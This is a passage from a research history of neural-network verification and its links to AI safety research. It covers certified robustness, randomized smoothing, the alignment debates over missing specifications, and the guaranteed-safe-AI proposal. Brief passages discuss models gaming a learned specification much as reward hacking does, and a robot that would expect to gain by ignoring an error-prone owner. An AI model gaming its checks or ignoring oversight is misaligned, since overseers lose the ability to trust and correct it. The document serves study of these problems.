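Here z is the list of the network's output scores, c is a list of weights and d is a constant. For robustness, c subtracts the score of the right class from the score of a wrong one, and the set contains all permitted changes to one picture. Changing c or the set gives a different property, such as a limit on a controller's output for a whole range of speeds. The property must still be a linear condition on the outputs, and the set of inputs must have a numerical description, so a property of "every picture of a pedestrian" still cannot be stated this way.

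In 2019 the team set out a program with three parts: searching for inputs that violate a specification, training networks to satisfy it, and proving that they do. The interval bound paper already contained all three. Gowal and colleagues attacked their networks with PGD and trained them with the bounds. As an independent check on the training method, they then ran a verification tool, a mixed-integer solver, on the smaller networks for up to ten minutes per picture. They counted a picture as an error if the solver could not finish.

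Some verification researchers were moving toward training at the same time. According to the summary in CAV's *Keynotes*, Swarat Chaudhuri of Rice University said in his July 2019 keynote at CAV, a leading verification conference, that properties of finished networks are hard to prove because the networks are too large and because there is little reason to expect a model to satisfy a property "that wasn't part of its training objective". He proposed coupling formal methods to training.

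### Randomized smoothing

All of these methods have to follow a set of inputs through every layer of a network, which kept them from working on large networks. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's answers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier from any existing one, which they call the base classifier. To classify a picture, the new classifier adds random noise to many copies of it, runs each copy through the base classifier, and returns the most common answer. Each pixel value gets independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ.

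Suppose the base classifier gives the most common answer with probability pA and the next most common with probability pB. Then the new classifier's answer stays the same for every change of length less than

R = (σ/2)(z(pA) − z(pB))

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. The normal quantile z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the quantiles are 1.28 and −1.28, and R is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. Within that limit, an attacker could change one pixel value by 163 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixel values by 5 each.

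The proof uses the worst base classifier that fits the two probabilities. Suppose it labels 90% of the noisy copies "pedestrian" and the rest "empty road". Its errors help an attacker most if they all lie on one side, beyond a flat boundary. Since 90% of the noise falls short of 1.28 standard deviations in any one direction, this boundary is 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64 from the picture. If the attacker moves the picture 0.3 toward the boundary, the share of "pedestrian" answers falls to 75%. At 0.64 it reaches 50%, and beyond that the answer can change. No other arrangement of the errors helps the attacker more, so any shift smaller than 0.64 is safe. This is also the largest radius that anyone can guarantee from these two probabilities alone, and earlier formulas for smoothing gave smaller ones.

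Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so a program estimates it:

1. The program classifies 100 noisy copies and picks the most common answer, here "pedestrian".
2. It classifies 100,000 new copies and counts how many are "pedestrian", say 90,000.
3. It computes a value that the true pA exceeds with 99.9% confidence, which is about 0.897, and sets pB to the remaining 0.103.
4. It reports a radius of 0.63. If the value in step 3 is not above 0.5, it gives no answer.

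The guarantee is therefore statistical, with a chance of up to 0.1% that the reported radius is wrong. The number of samples also limits the radius the program can certify, to about 3.8σ even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer. More noise permits larger radii but hides more of the picture, so accuracy falls. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the classifier was right on 67% of unchanged pictures with σ = 0.25 and on 44% with σ = 1.

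Developers have to train the base classifier on noisy pictures, since a network trained only on clean ones may fail on noisy ones. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. A prediction without a certificate used only 100 noisy copies and took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier declined to answer for 12% of pictures. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker could cause such refusals by altering a picture until the two leading answers are almost equally common.

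Smoothing was the only certified defense that worked on full-size ImageNet pictures in 2019. In tests on small photographs, it also certified more pictures than the later version of Wong and Kolter's method at every radius. When Cohen and colleagues used the same small network for both, smoothing was still ahead at all but the smallest radii. They suggest this is because certified training restricts a network so strongly that many of its weights become zero. Unlike smoothing, however, Wong and Kolter's method gives a guarantee that is certain, at least up to rounding error.

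The table gives certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a method both classifies correctly and proves stable.

| Method | Pictures | Permitted change | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues (one hidden layer) | Handwritten digits | 0.1 per pixel | 65% |
| Wong and Kolter | Handwritten digits | 0.1 per pixel | 94.2% |
| Gowal and colleagues | Handwritten digits | 0.1 per pixel | 97.8% |
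| Gowal and colleagues | Handwritten digits | 0.3 per pixel | 92.0% |
| Gowal and colleagues | Small color photographs, 10 classes | 8/255 per pixel | 32.0% |
| Gowal and colleagues | ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | 1/255 per pixel | 6.1% |
| Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | Total length 0.5 | 49% |
| Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | Total length 1 | 37% |
| Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | Total length 3 | 12% |

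The two ImageNet results limit changes to the picture differently. A full-size picture has about 150,000 pixel values, and changing each by one brightness level makes a change with a total length of 1.5. So a certificate for length 0.5 covers a large change to a few pixels, but not the tiny uniform change that Gowal and colleagues allowed.

### Are small pixel changes the right threat?

Gilmer and colleagues objected to how nearly all of this research described the attacker. One of them was Ian Goodfellow, who had helped to explain adversarial examples in 2014. They found more than fifty papers on defenses that assumed the attacker receives a randomly chosen picture and may change it only by a small, fixed amount. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and could not find a convincing one.

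Real attackers have other constraints. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match wants to get past an automatic copyright filter, and the viewers will put up with obvious cropping. A spammer can design a picture from scratch, as long as it contains the advertisement. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could cover it with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing ones.

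They also argued that the mathematical distance is a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hardly visible, but it is a large change by any of the usual measures. Dimming a picture by 10% is also hard to notice, but it changes the white pixels by 25 levels, about three times the largest change in the tests on small color photographs.

Finally, Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anybody should want a stop sign classifier that resists tiny changes but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs. Certified training did lead to more such mistakes on harder pictures. On the reduced ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues' certified network misclassified 84% of unchanged pictures, compared with 49% for a network with ordinary training.

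Researchers working on certified defenses accepted part of this. Wong and Kolter write that small changes are "by no means the only set of possible attacks", and mention glasses that fooled a face recognition system and simple rotations that fooled image networks. They leave it to future work to describe the changes that a network should withstand. Verification researchers also considered more natural changes. According to the FLoC 2018 program, one talk at the Oxford summit was about guarantees against scratches and changes in camera angle or lighting.

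Gilmer and colleagues limited their criticism to work that claims to improve security, and agreed that there are other reasons to study small changes. For verification, the best reason is that a small pixel change can be defined exactly in numbers, so researchers can test whether any proof method works on a large network before they try it on a change that is harder to define, such as fog. This justifies the research as a test of methods, but it does not show that a certified classifier is safe in a car, and the criticism still applies to anyone who uses certified accuracy as evidence of security.

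### Did certified and adversarial training compete?

Adversarial training and certified training both try to minimize the network's worst-case error over all permitted changes, which neither can calculate exactly during training. Adversarial training estimates this error with an attack, and the estimate is too low if a stronger attack exists. Certified training uses an upper bound, which is too high if the relaxation is loose. The two estimates are useful together because the true error rate lies between them. Wong and Kolter describe their work as the next step after adversarial training.

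As methods of training, they did compete, and researchers compared them on the same pictures. For handwritten digits, certified training cost little accuracy and gave a guarantee, so there was not much reason to prefer an adversarially trained network. On harder pictures the choice was difficult. Gowal and colleagues' results for the reduced ImageNet, with a limit of one brightness level per pixel, were:

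| Error rate | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Interval bound training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged pictures | 48.84% | 51.52% | 84.04% |
| Pictures changed by PGD | 100% | 70.03% | 90.88% |
| Highest error rate that the proof allows | No useful bound | No useful bound | 93.87% |

A developer who wanted the most correct answers under known attacks would have chosen adversarial training, which got 30% of the attacked pictures right, compared with 9% for the certified network. The certified network's advantage was a proof for 6% of the pictures.

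## Why the two research communities stayed largely separate

Certified training was unusual because verification and machine learning researchers worked on the same problem with much the same mathematics. On most other safety problems they worked apart, plausibly because nobody could write a specification for much of what learning researchers wanted, verification tools could not handle large networks, the two groups had different funders and conferences, and they disagreed about long-term risk.

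### Measuring the distance

The 2017 revision of the verified AI proposal by Seshia and colleagues has 74 references. Three of them concern the risks of AI in general: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2015 open letter, and an article by Tom Dietterich and Eric Horvitz. Another five are about adversarial examples, and three are about inverse reinforcement learning. Most of the rest are about verification and control.

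Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, looked at far more papers, using a map of science from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The map groups papers into clusters based on citations between them. They found eight clusters on AI safety topics, with 15,197 papers, and a ninth on the risks and future of AI. The table leaves out two clusters on interpretability, which is research on how models work inside.

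| Cluster | Papers | Estimated share of relevant papers |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Adversarial examples, poisoned training data and security | 967 | 82% |
| Testing and verifying machine learning systems | 781 | 79% |
| Learning goals from people (three clusters) | 4,039 | 62% to 81% |
| Risks and future of AI | 1,268 | 41% |

On this map, work on testing and verifying learned systems had its own cluster, which also held some papers on adversarial examples. *Concrete Problems* was in a different cluster, on risks and the future, where it was the second most cited work, behind Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and ahead of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

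Toner and Acharya call their study exploratory, with good reason. Their keywords include "adversarial example" and "safe exploration" but not "verification". A cluster also qualified only if at least half of its papers were about AI, so a cluster on proofs for vehicles with learned controllers could easily have dropped out. The estimates are rough too. For one cluster on learning goals from people, they give the share of relevant papers as 81% in one table and 56% in another.

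Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted papers from 1985 to 2019 in three databases and found a marked increase after 2015. They searched for eleven topics, including reward hacking and distributional shift, and refined each search until about 90% of the results were relevant. They left out verifiability because searches for it proved "elusive", probably in part because "verification" also appears in papers about checking signatures, faces and fingerprints. The lack of a separate figure for verification therefore reflects the search terms, not the amount of research. The count also missed part of the learning-centered work, since much of it appeared only as preprints or blog posts, and MIRI had decided not to publish most of its research.

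Joint authorship would be better evidence than citations, which Roytburg and Miller (2025) consider a noisy sign of whether researchers have taken up each other's ideas. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, they used joint authorship to measure the distance between AI safety and AI ethics, the study of fairness, accountability and present harms. In 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same group, compared with about 50% if two groups of equal size mixed at random. None of the twelve conferences is on formal methods, so there is no such figure for verification. Applying the same method to CAV and NeurIPS, leading conferences in verification and machine learning, would supply one.

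### A goal that nobody could write down

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, often said they doubted verification because they had no formal specification Φ to prove. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, examined this objection in February 2018.

Christiano was concerned with worst-case rather than average performance, because a single failure of a powerful system could cause irreversible damage. He considered adversarial training, verification, and transparency (understanding what happens inside a model) as ways to rule out such failures. He doubted that a search for failures would find them all. If finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, a search a million times as long finds only about 20 more, because 2²⁰ is about a million. The world is far more varied than any training procedure, so it will produce failures that the search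 missed.

For verification, he saw problems of complexity and of specification. Complexity seemed manageable, because developers can train a model to be easy to verify and may need to prove only an undemanding property. Specification looked at first like "an unfixable deal-breaker", but he suggested three ways around it:

- *A slow model as the specification.* Developers train a slow, careful model of a human overseer and prove that a fast model never does anything the slow one would reject. The slow model must then be right.
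- *Trust built up in steps.* In a scheme called amplification, a person answers hard questions with help from copies of a model. If developers can trust the first step, which might cover only a few kinds of question, verification could pass that trust on to each stronger model.
- *Relaxation.* Certified training works with a larger set of network outputs than real pictures can produce. Christiano proposed extending a program that recognizes catastrophes to such imaginary cases, and then checking that no attack, real or imaginary, leads to one.

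He found none of these satisfactory alone but thought verification could still be useful alongside other methods. He also said he did not work in any of these areas.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that specification "seems like a deal-breaker, unless combined with other methods". He accepted that verification might in theory carry guarantees from one model to another, but expected this to require a lot of resources. Most verifiers are designed on the assumption that the specification Φ can be checked quickly and without limit. A person's judgment can't be consulted that way, unlike a condition such as "y never exceeds 1". If a person needs ten seconds to judge one case, judging a billion cases would take more than 300 years.

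Christiano answered that a specification somewhat slower than the model should only somewhat increase the computation needed for verification. Shah thought a worst-case guarantee would require consulting the specification vastly more often than training does, and that the ratio would get worse in complex environments. Christiano doubted that this was true in general, since verification might add little computation when the desired behavior is hard to learn but the safety property is easy to satisfy. Shah agreed that the problem would not always arise. Their views ended up closer than the word "deal-breaker" suggests, but neither had a working example.

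*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Jan Leike and his coauthors at DeepMind, mainly proposed training a reward model, a network that learns from human feedback to score an agent's behavior, and then training the agent to earn high scores. It listed formal verification as one of five sources of trust in the trained agent, along with design choices, testing, interpretability and theoretical guarantees. Either a machine-checked proof or a score on a secret test held by a third party could serve as a "safety certificate" to convince outsiders.

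Leike and his coauthors suggested that a learned model could supply the specification Φ. For the office-cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems*, Φ might require that the reward model never give the robot's actions a negative score. The robot's controller and the reward model are both networks, so Φ is an exact statement about arithmetic that a verifier could in principle prove. But if the reward model gives a good score for throwing away a cellphone, the robot can throw away every phone in the office and still satisfy Φ. Leike and his coauthors acknowledged that such a proof is "only as useful as this learned specification is accurate". They added that a model trained to be easy to verify may exploit gaps in the specification, much as an agent hacks its reward, and they proposed the same remedy of continuing to correct the specification with human feedback.

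Daniel Filan, of Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, argued in 2019 in *verification and transparency* that the two activities are "sort of the same". Both help people learn true facts about a system. Someone using a verifier has to state a property first, while a transparency tool produces something to study, such as a picture of what makes a unit in a network respond, which may lead the person studying it to think of new properties. An engineer who finds that a pedestrian detector responds mostly to legs could then ask whether it misses people behind parked cars.

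Filan's point is relevant to the missing Φ because an engineer who works this way does not need a complete specification at the start. When a reader objected that transparency only makes verification possible, Filan replied that verification also helps transparency, since proving many properties of a system helps people see how it works. Another reader pointed out that programming languages that rule out certain errors automatically also rule out some correct programs. Filan agreed but thought this was often an advantage. He had spent only about half an hour of focused thought on the idea, and he offered no test of it on a network.

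The record mostly supports this explanation. Machine learning researchers adopted formal proof for small pixel changes, which are easy to define numerically, but rarely for side effects, reward hacking or oversight. The difficulty remains even in small experiments. In the vase test that Amodei and colleagues proposed, a verifier could check that the trained agent never breaks a vase in any arrangement. But the test was meant to find a training method that also prevents damage nobody has thought to list, and no Φ exists for that damage.

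### What Russell means by "provably beneficial"

Stuart Russell, whose stated aim is "provably beneficial" AI, proposed a kind of proof that does not need a written goal. According to the FLoC 2018 program, he called for "a fundamental reorientation of the field" in his Oxford summit talk of that title, away from systems that optimize whatever objective people give them.

The mathematical basis is a game between a person and a machine, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell published in 2016. As *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* describes it, the game has three steps:

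1. The person and the agent start with the same probabilities for what the person might want.
2. The person finds out what they want. The agent does not.
3. Both act to get the person what they want.

The agent has to infer the goal from the person's behavior, so the person has a reason to act in ways that reveal it, even if that is less efficient.

The same four researchers also studied an agent that can let a person stop it, and a small example shows what they could prove. The cleaning robot finds a pile of papers and estimates an 80% chance that they are trash and a 20% chance that they matter. Removing them is worth 10 points to their owner if they are trash and −20 if they matter. Removing them without asking is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points on average, and leaving them is worth 0. If the robot asks, the owner lets it remove only trash, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 points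 on average.

Asking is never worse, whatever the numbers are. If U is the unknown value of the action to the owner, then

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over the robot's probabilities. The left side is the value of asking, because the owner permits the action only if U is positive. The right side is the better of acting and doing nothing.

The theorem holds for every set of probabilities, so nobody has to write down what the owner wants. But it assumes that asking loses no points and that the owner answers correctly. If the owner answers wrongly a fraction e of the time, asking is worth 8 − 12e, which is less than 4 once e exceeds one third. The robot would then expect to do better by ignoring the owner. The robot's probabilities also matter. If it is certain that the papers are trash, it expects 10 points with or without asking, so it has no reason to ask, even if the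 pile contains a signed contract. Leike and his coauthors similarly criticize the three-step game because its results depend on the quality of the starting probabilities.

A verifier such as Reluplex proves a narrow property of an existing network. Russell's theorem is about an ideal agent that calculates every average exactly, and it does not show that any trained network behaves like that agent. Showing this would be a verification problem. The property to be proved, Φ, would be precise, but the usual difficulties of scale and of describing the environment would remain, and the environment here includes the person. The two kinds of proof would therefore be useful together, but the shared word "provably" may have made them look more alike than they were.

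### The size of the networks

Scale was the most visible obstacle. In 2017 Seshia and colleagues wrote that modeling a network with "thousands of parameters" could be challenging enough even after training had stopped. By the end of 2019, the largest trained models were far beyond any verifier:

| Network | Parameters | What researchers could guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance networks (2017) | 13,000 each | Properties over whole ranges of the inputs |
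| Largest verified networks (2018), according to Leike and his coauthors | Over 1 million | Mostly stability around single pictures |
| Photograph classifier with randomized smoothing (2019) | About 25 million | Stability around single pictures, with high probability |
| GPT-2, OpenAI's language model (February 2019) | 1.5 billion | Nothing comparable |
| T5, Google's language model (October 2019) | 11 billion | Nothing comparable |

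T5 had about 11 billion parameters. But in 2018, Leike and his coauthors thought that verifying practically sized reinforcement learning models "might soon be within reach".

Scale does not seem to have been the main reason for the separation. If it had been, researchers would have cooperated first on small networks, but they came together over image classifiers, which were among the hardest networks to verify. Shields work with agents of any size, yet in 2017 their inventors still found the two fields mostly isolated. Many experiments on side effects and safe exploration also used small simulated worlds, where scale was less of an obstacle.

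Verification researchers also sometimes put other problems ahead of scale. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) lists three assumptions of existing tools that fail for real autonomous systems. One is that they are given a symbolic description of the world, such as the positions of all the pedestrians. The paper nevertheless calls pessimism about formal methods for autonomous control "premature".

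Scale and specification were still obstacles in 2025. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), formal verification "suffers from serious scalability challenges". It also often cannot handle semantic properties, which depend on what an input means and usually cannot be written as a formula.

### Funders and meeting places

Government agencies paid for most of the verification work described so far. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, for example, acknowledge four National Science Foundation grants, a Defense Department graduate fellowship, and support from a research center sponsored by DARPA and a semiconductor industry body. Companies and private donors funded most of the learning-centered agenda.

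| | Verification of learned systems | Learning-centered safety |
|---|---|---|
| Main funders | National Science Foundation, DARPA, other defense agencies | Google, DeepMind and OpenAI; Open Philanthropy and other donors |
| Main venues | CAV, High Confidence Software and Systems (HCSS), NASA's formal methods conference | NeurIPS, ICML, preprints, blogs and forums |
| Money from the other side | Future of Life Institute grants to Platzer, Aiken and Kumar | DARPA award to Kolter for certified training |

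At the HCSS conference in Annapolis in May 2018, Neema gave the opening talk, on Assured Autonomy. Clark Barrett, who co-developed Reluplex, spoke about verified neural networks, and a member of Platzer's group presented their theorem prover. The other speakers came mainly from universities, defense contractors and government, and none of the 21 speakers was from Google, DeepMind or OpenAI.

*Safety at OpenAI* (Irving, 2019), a talk given in April 2019, includes a partial chart of the company's structure with four groups under safety: Reflection, Clarity, Foresight and Robustness. Theorem proving appears elsewhere in the slides, as an example of reasoning, a capability OpenAI wanted to improve. Verification researchers used theorem proving to check systems, whereas OpenAI treated it as a task for systems to learn. Verification also had little presence on the AI Alignment Forum, a website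 where researchers such as Christiano and Filan discussed their work. The forum's page on the topic, *Verification*, is still a stub.

Separate conferences probably slowed cooperation even where there were no other obstacles. Reviewers for a verification conference want to know whether a method is sound, while reviewers for a machine learning conference usually want to see better results on a standard test. A researcher who combines the two fields has to satisfy both groups, which use different vocabularies.

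Funders and conferences alone did not keep the two communities apart. In 2017, the Berkeley group behind the verified AI proposal presented its tests of driving networks at a workshop of ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Wong and Kolter, who had DARPA funding, published proofs as machine learning research. Shared conferences do not guarantee collaboration either. Roytburg and Miller found that most collaborations among AI safety and AI ethics researchers stayed within one group, even though both groups published at many of the same conferences.

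### The dispute over long-term risk

Much of the audience at the Pittsburgh workshop in June 2016 was skeptical of long-term risk. One attendee thought that *Concrete Problems* covered much the same ground as MIRI's research in somewhat different language, and that mainstream researchers received it far better. If he was right, some work lost an audience because it was associated with superintelligence. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) raises the related concern that framing AI safety around existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) may exclude researchers who approach safety in other ways.

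The dispute nevertheless does little to explain the distance between verification and machine learning. MIRI, among the organizations most worried about superintelligence, approached verification researchers earlier than most machine learning laboratories did. The Oxford summit, held at a conference of logicians, included a half-hour talk that took the concerns of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking seriously. The dispute probably matters more among the groups that Roytburg and Miller studied, because some ethics researchers argue that attention to distant catastrophes takes money and talent away from addressing harms that are already happening.

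### Researchers who worked on both sides

Russell, Kohli of DeepMind and Steinhardt, who cowrote *Concrete Problems*, do not fit on one side of the divide, since all three had combined an interest in proof with work on machine learning by 2018.

Dorsa Sadigh, who co-wrote the verified AI proposal, also studied how machines can learn what people want. In 2016 she, Sastry, Seshia and Anca Dragan published a method for a self-driving car to learn about nearby drivers, for instance by moving slightly toward their lane and watching how they respond. The next year the same four showed people pairs of simulated car journeys, asked which they preferred, and inferred a reward function from the answers. Dragan had also worked with Russell on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, so she had collaborated with researchers in both programs.

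The two communities used inverse reinforcement learning for different purposes. The verified AI proposal discusses it as a way to model human drivers, who are part of the environment E. A car that knows what nearby drivers want can predict their movements better, but its own specification Φ, to keep its distance, stays the same. In Russell's research program, the machine learns the goal it is supposed to serve, so the learned goal replaces Φ. A learning error would therefore make the car's predictions worse, but it would make Russell's machine pursue the wrong goal.

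A few people can be responsible for much of the contact between two fields. Roytburg and Miller found that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics research. Their study does not cover verification, but the same few names recur at Dagstuhl, in Oxford and in the work on certified training, so the links between verification and machine learning safety may have been just as fragile.

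### Competition for money, people and a name

The two communities seldom applied to the same funders. An exception was the Future of Life Institute, whose 2015 grants went to projects of both kinds. DARPA funded assured vehicles, which few alignment researchers wanted to build, and OpenAI and DeepMind paid their own staff.

Competition for people is harder to judge, because none of these bibliometric studies tracks careers. Universities and company laboratories must have recruited some of the same graduates. But Steinhardt and Kohli began working on proofs while staying in machine learning, so one agenda could gain researchers without the other losing them.

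The two communities came closest to competing over the name "AI safety". ETO's *how we define ai safety tools*, from a project at the Georgetown center, acknowledges that the field has no widely accepted standards for what belongs to it. Toner and Acharya took their categories from three documents by DeepMind researchers, Open Philanthropy and a group that reviewed research on the safety of artificial general intelligence. All three documents came from the machine learning side, so Toner and Acharya counted verification mainly as a kind of robustness research.

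The two groups also used the same words differently. Juric and colleagues adopted DeepMind's division of the field into specification, robustness and assurance. In that scheme, specification means defining a system's purpose, and assurance means monitoring, understanding and controlling the system in operation. To a verification researcher, a specification is an exact formula, and assurance is justified confidence that a system meets its specification. In *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021) found a similar difference in the use of "safety". Engineers apply the word to a whole system and its hazards, while machine learning papers often use it loosely for a model's resistance to attacks. After reviewing 300 papers, they described a "missing connection" between machine learning research and established safety principles.

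Some verification researchers also called their work AI safety. Fulton and Platzer listed "AI Safety" as a keyword in 2018, and the ETH Zurich group titled its Oxford talk "AI Safety and Robustness with Abstract Interpretation". Others chose terms such as "verified AI" and "assured autonomy". The term "AI safety" came to mean the learning-centered agenda largely because its researchers used it most, and there is little sign that the two communities competed over it.

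### Which explanation fits best

A good explanation of the separation should also account for where the groups did meet. The table compares the groups' actual contact on four kinds of problem with the contact one would expect if a single cause had been decisive.

| Problem | Actual contact | If the cause was a missing Φ | If it was funders and venues | If it was scale | If it was long-term risk |
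|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes to pictures | Close | Close | Little | Little | Close |
| Safe exploration | Little | Close | Little | Close | Close |
| Side effects, reward hacking, oversight | Very little | Little | Little | Some | Some |
| Programs that reason about themselves | Some | Close | Little | Close | Little |

The explanation that fits best is that some machine learning safety problems had no formal specification to verify against. Small pixel changes can be defined exactly, and so can the requirement that a program never prove anything false, which Ramana Kumar's grant addressed and which interested MIRI. For reward hacking and oversight, the research problem is the lack of a specification.

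Separate funders and publication venues were a secondary reason the two communities stayed apart. They help explain why the fields worked in parallel on safe exploration, where a missing formal specification was not the obstacle, since a requirement such as "the tank must never overflow" is easy to write. The lack of a model of the environment was also part of the reason. Shields, which block unsafe actions, need such a model, and many learning researchers were looking for methods that work without one.

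Scale was the third most important reason for the separation. It limited what the two communities could achieve together more than it determined where they met, and it mattered more as language models grew. The dispute over long-term risk was the least important reason, mainly because MIRI took an early interest in verification.

The ranking rests on four cases and on judgments about how much contact counts as "close", so the order of the last two is uncertain. The causes also influenced one another. DARPA concentrated on vehicles partly because distances and speeds are easy to specify, and its funding then drew verification researchers toward vehicles and away from problems that lacked a formal specification.

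## The joint agenda after 2020 and the objections to it

Jeannette Wing spoke at the Pittsburgh workshop in 2016, when she worked at Microsoft. By 2020 she was at Columbia University, asking what a verifier should be given when the system it checks has learned from data. In 2024 she joined sixteen researchers from both communities in proposing AI systems with safety guarantees. Critics attacked the proposal within months, and the largest program built on it, in the UK, has since changed direction.

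### Data as part of the proof

Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes the usual verification task as E, M ⊨ P, which means that a model M has the property P in the environment E. These are the E, S and Φ of the verified AI proposal in other letters. For a learned model she replaces the environment with data:

D, M ⊨ P

D covers the data that developers already have and the unseen data that the model will receive in use.

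An ordinary proof holds for every input, but a learned model only has to work on the data that real conditions produce, so Wing wants the proof to cover a stated class of data distributions. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 20% at night, and the property P to be proved is that it misses at most 3% overall. If a fraction q of the pictures are taken at night, the detector misses (1 + 19q)% of pedestrians, so P holds as long as no more than about 10.5% of the pictures are taken at night. In a winter month when 40% are taken at night, the detector misses 8.6% and the proof does not apply.

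The assumptions about unseen data, D, still have to be justified. Wing notes that they may be the same ones developers used to build the model, which would make the argument circular. She suggests checking them separately with statistical tools, or starting from a description small enough for people to inspect. She also adds fairness and privacy to the list of desired properties, but warns that some, such as transparency, "may not be formalizable".

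Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry published the journal version of their proposal, *Toward verified artificial intelligence*, in 2022. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that it contains 15 principles; Seshia and colleagues had listed five in 2017. The new version could draw on Scenic, VerifAI and certified image classifiers, none of which existed in 2016.

It also suggests how to combine proofs about parts of a system when some parts have no specification, a problem the Berkeley group had left open. The researchers propose algorithms that divide a system into parts and infer a contract for each. Such an algorithm might start from the requirement that the braking car must not hit the object, and derive that the camera has to report the object at least 35 m ahead and that the brakes have to stop the car within 35 m of a report. The camera's contract still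 mentions "the object", so a verifier cannot check it against pixels alone.

The article no longer cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which the earlier version had named as a complementary view. Lack of space may be the reason, since the article has 40 references and the earlier version had 74.

### Seventeen authors and three components

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has authors from both formal verification and machine learning. Seshia, Wing, Clark Barrett (who co-developed Reluplex), Alessandro Abate and Joseph Halpern work on logic and verification. Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Christian Szegedy and Joar Skalse come from machine learning and its safety problems, and Max Tegmark had co-written the 2015 research priorities. The lead author, David Dalrymple, worked at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Four of the paper's authors credit the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley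 Park with showing them how similar their agendas were. But none of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems* worked on the paper, and no author lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic as an affiliation.

Dalrymple and colleagues call a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee from three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world (E in the verified AI proposal);
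- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable (Φ);
- a verifier, which certifies that the system satisfies the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not (the proof procedure).

The largest difference from 2016 concerns the system, S. The verifier may check each output before it takes effect, without examining the network, much as a shield checks a learning agent's actions. Nobody then has to prove anything about billions of weights, but more depends on the world model, which has to handle both uncertainty with known probabilities and uncertainty where only the set of possibilities is known.

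Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Lowest level | A level in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: assumptions only implicit in the training data | 3: probabilistic models of cause and effect, fully audited by experts | 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification (0–7) | 0: none | 4: a logical formula in which neural networks recognize human concepts | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
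| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for failures from outside the system | 10: a sound bound, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Only levels 8 to 10 of the verifier scale count as strong guarantees. VerifAI's searches would be at about level 4 and Reluplex's proofs at about level 9. But Reluplex proved narrow, hand-written properties, which are at level 3 on the specification scale. Specifications at level 4 have the pedestrian problem again, because a network determines who counts as a pedestrian.

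The guarantee also weakens if the world model may be wrong. Suppose it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps in the model. Then the system is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1% and one step per second, this bound is 99% after ten seconds but only 2.7% after an hour. With ε at one in a million, it is 99.6% after an hour. This is one reason to verify a system for a limited time and then check it again, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. However, nobody knows ε for situations that have not yet occurred.

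### Dickson's critique

Andrew Dickson published a long critique in August 2024. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, expects five limits in the near term:

- Proofs will cover rough approximations of the physical world, over short periods.
- The most worrying threats are too complex to model.
- Nobody can measure the starting conditions that such models need.
- AI will not help much with modeling until it far exceeds human ability, which is too late.
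- Anyone who wants to rely on a proof about a machine will have to keep inspecting the machine.

He cites the 2021 Mars lander as a real success. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect code would leave about 80% of it.

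The dispute was sharpest over DNA. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a system that checks, for any DNA sequence, whether the risk of harmful use stays below a set bound. Dickson replies that predicting what a new virus does to a person would mean simulating a body of about 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing library, estimates in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a similar proposal would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

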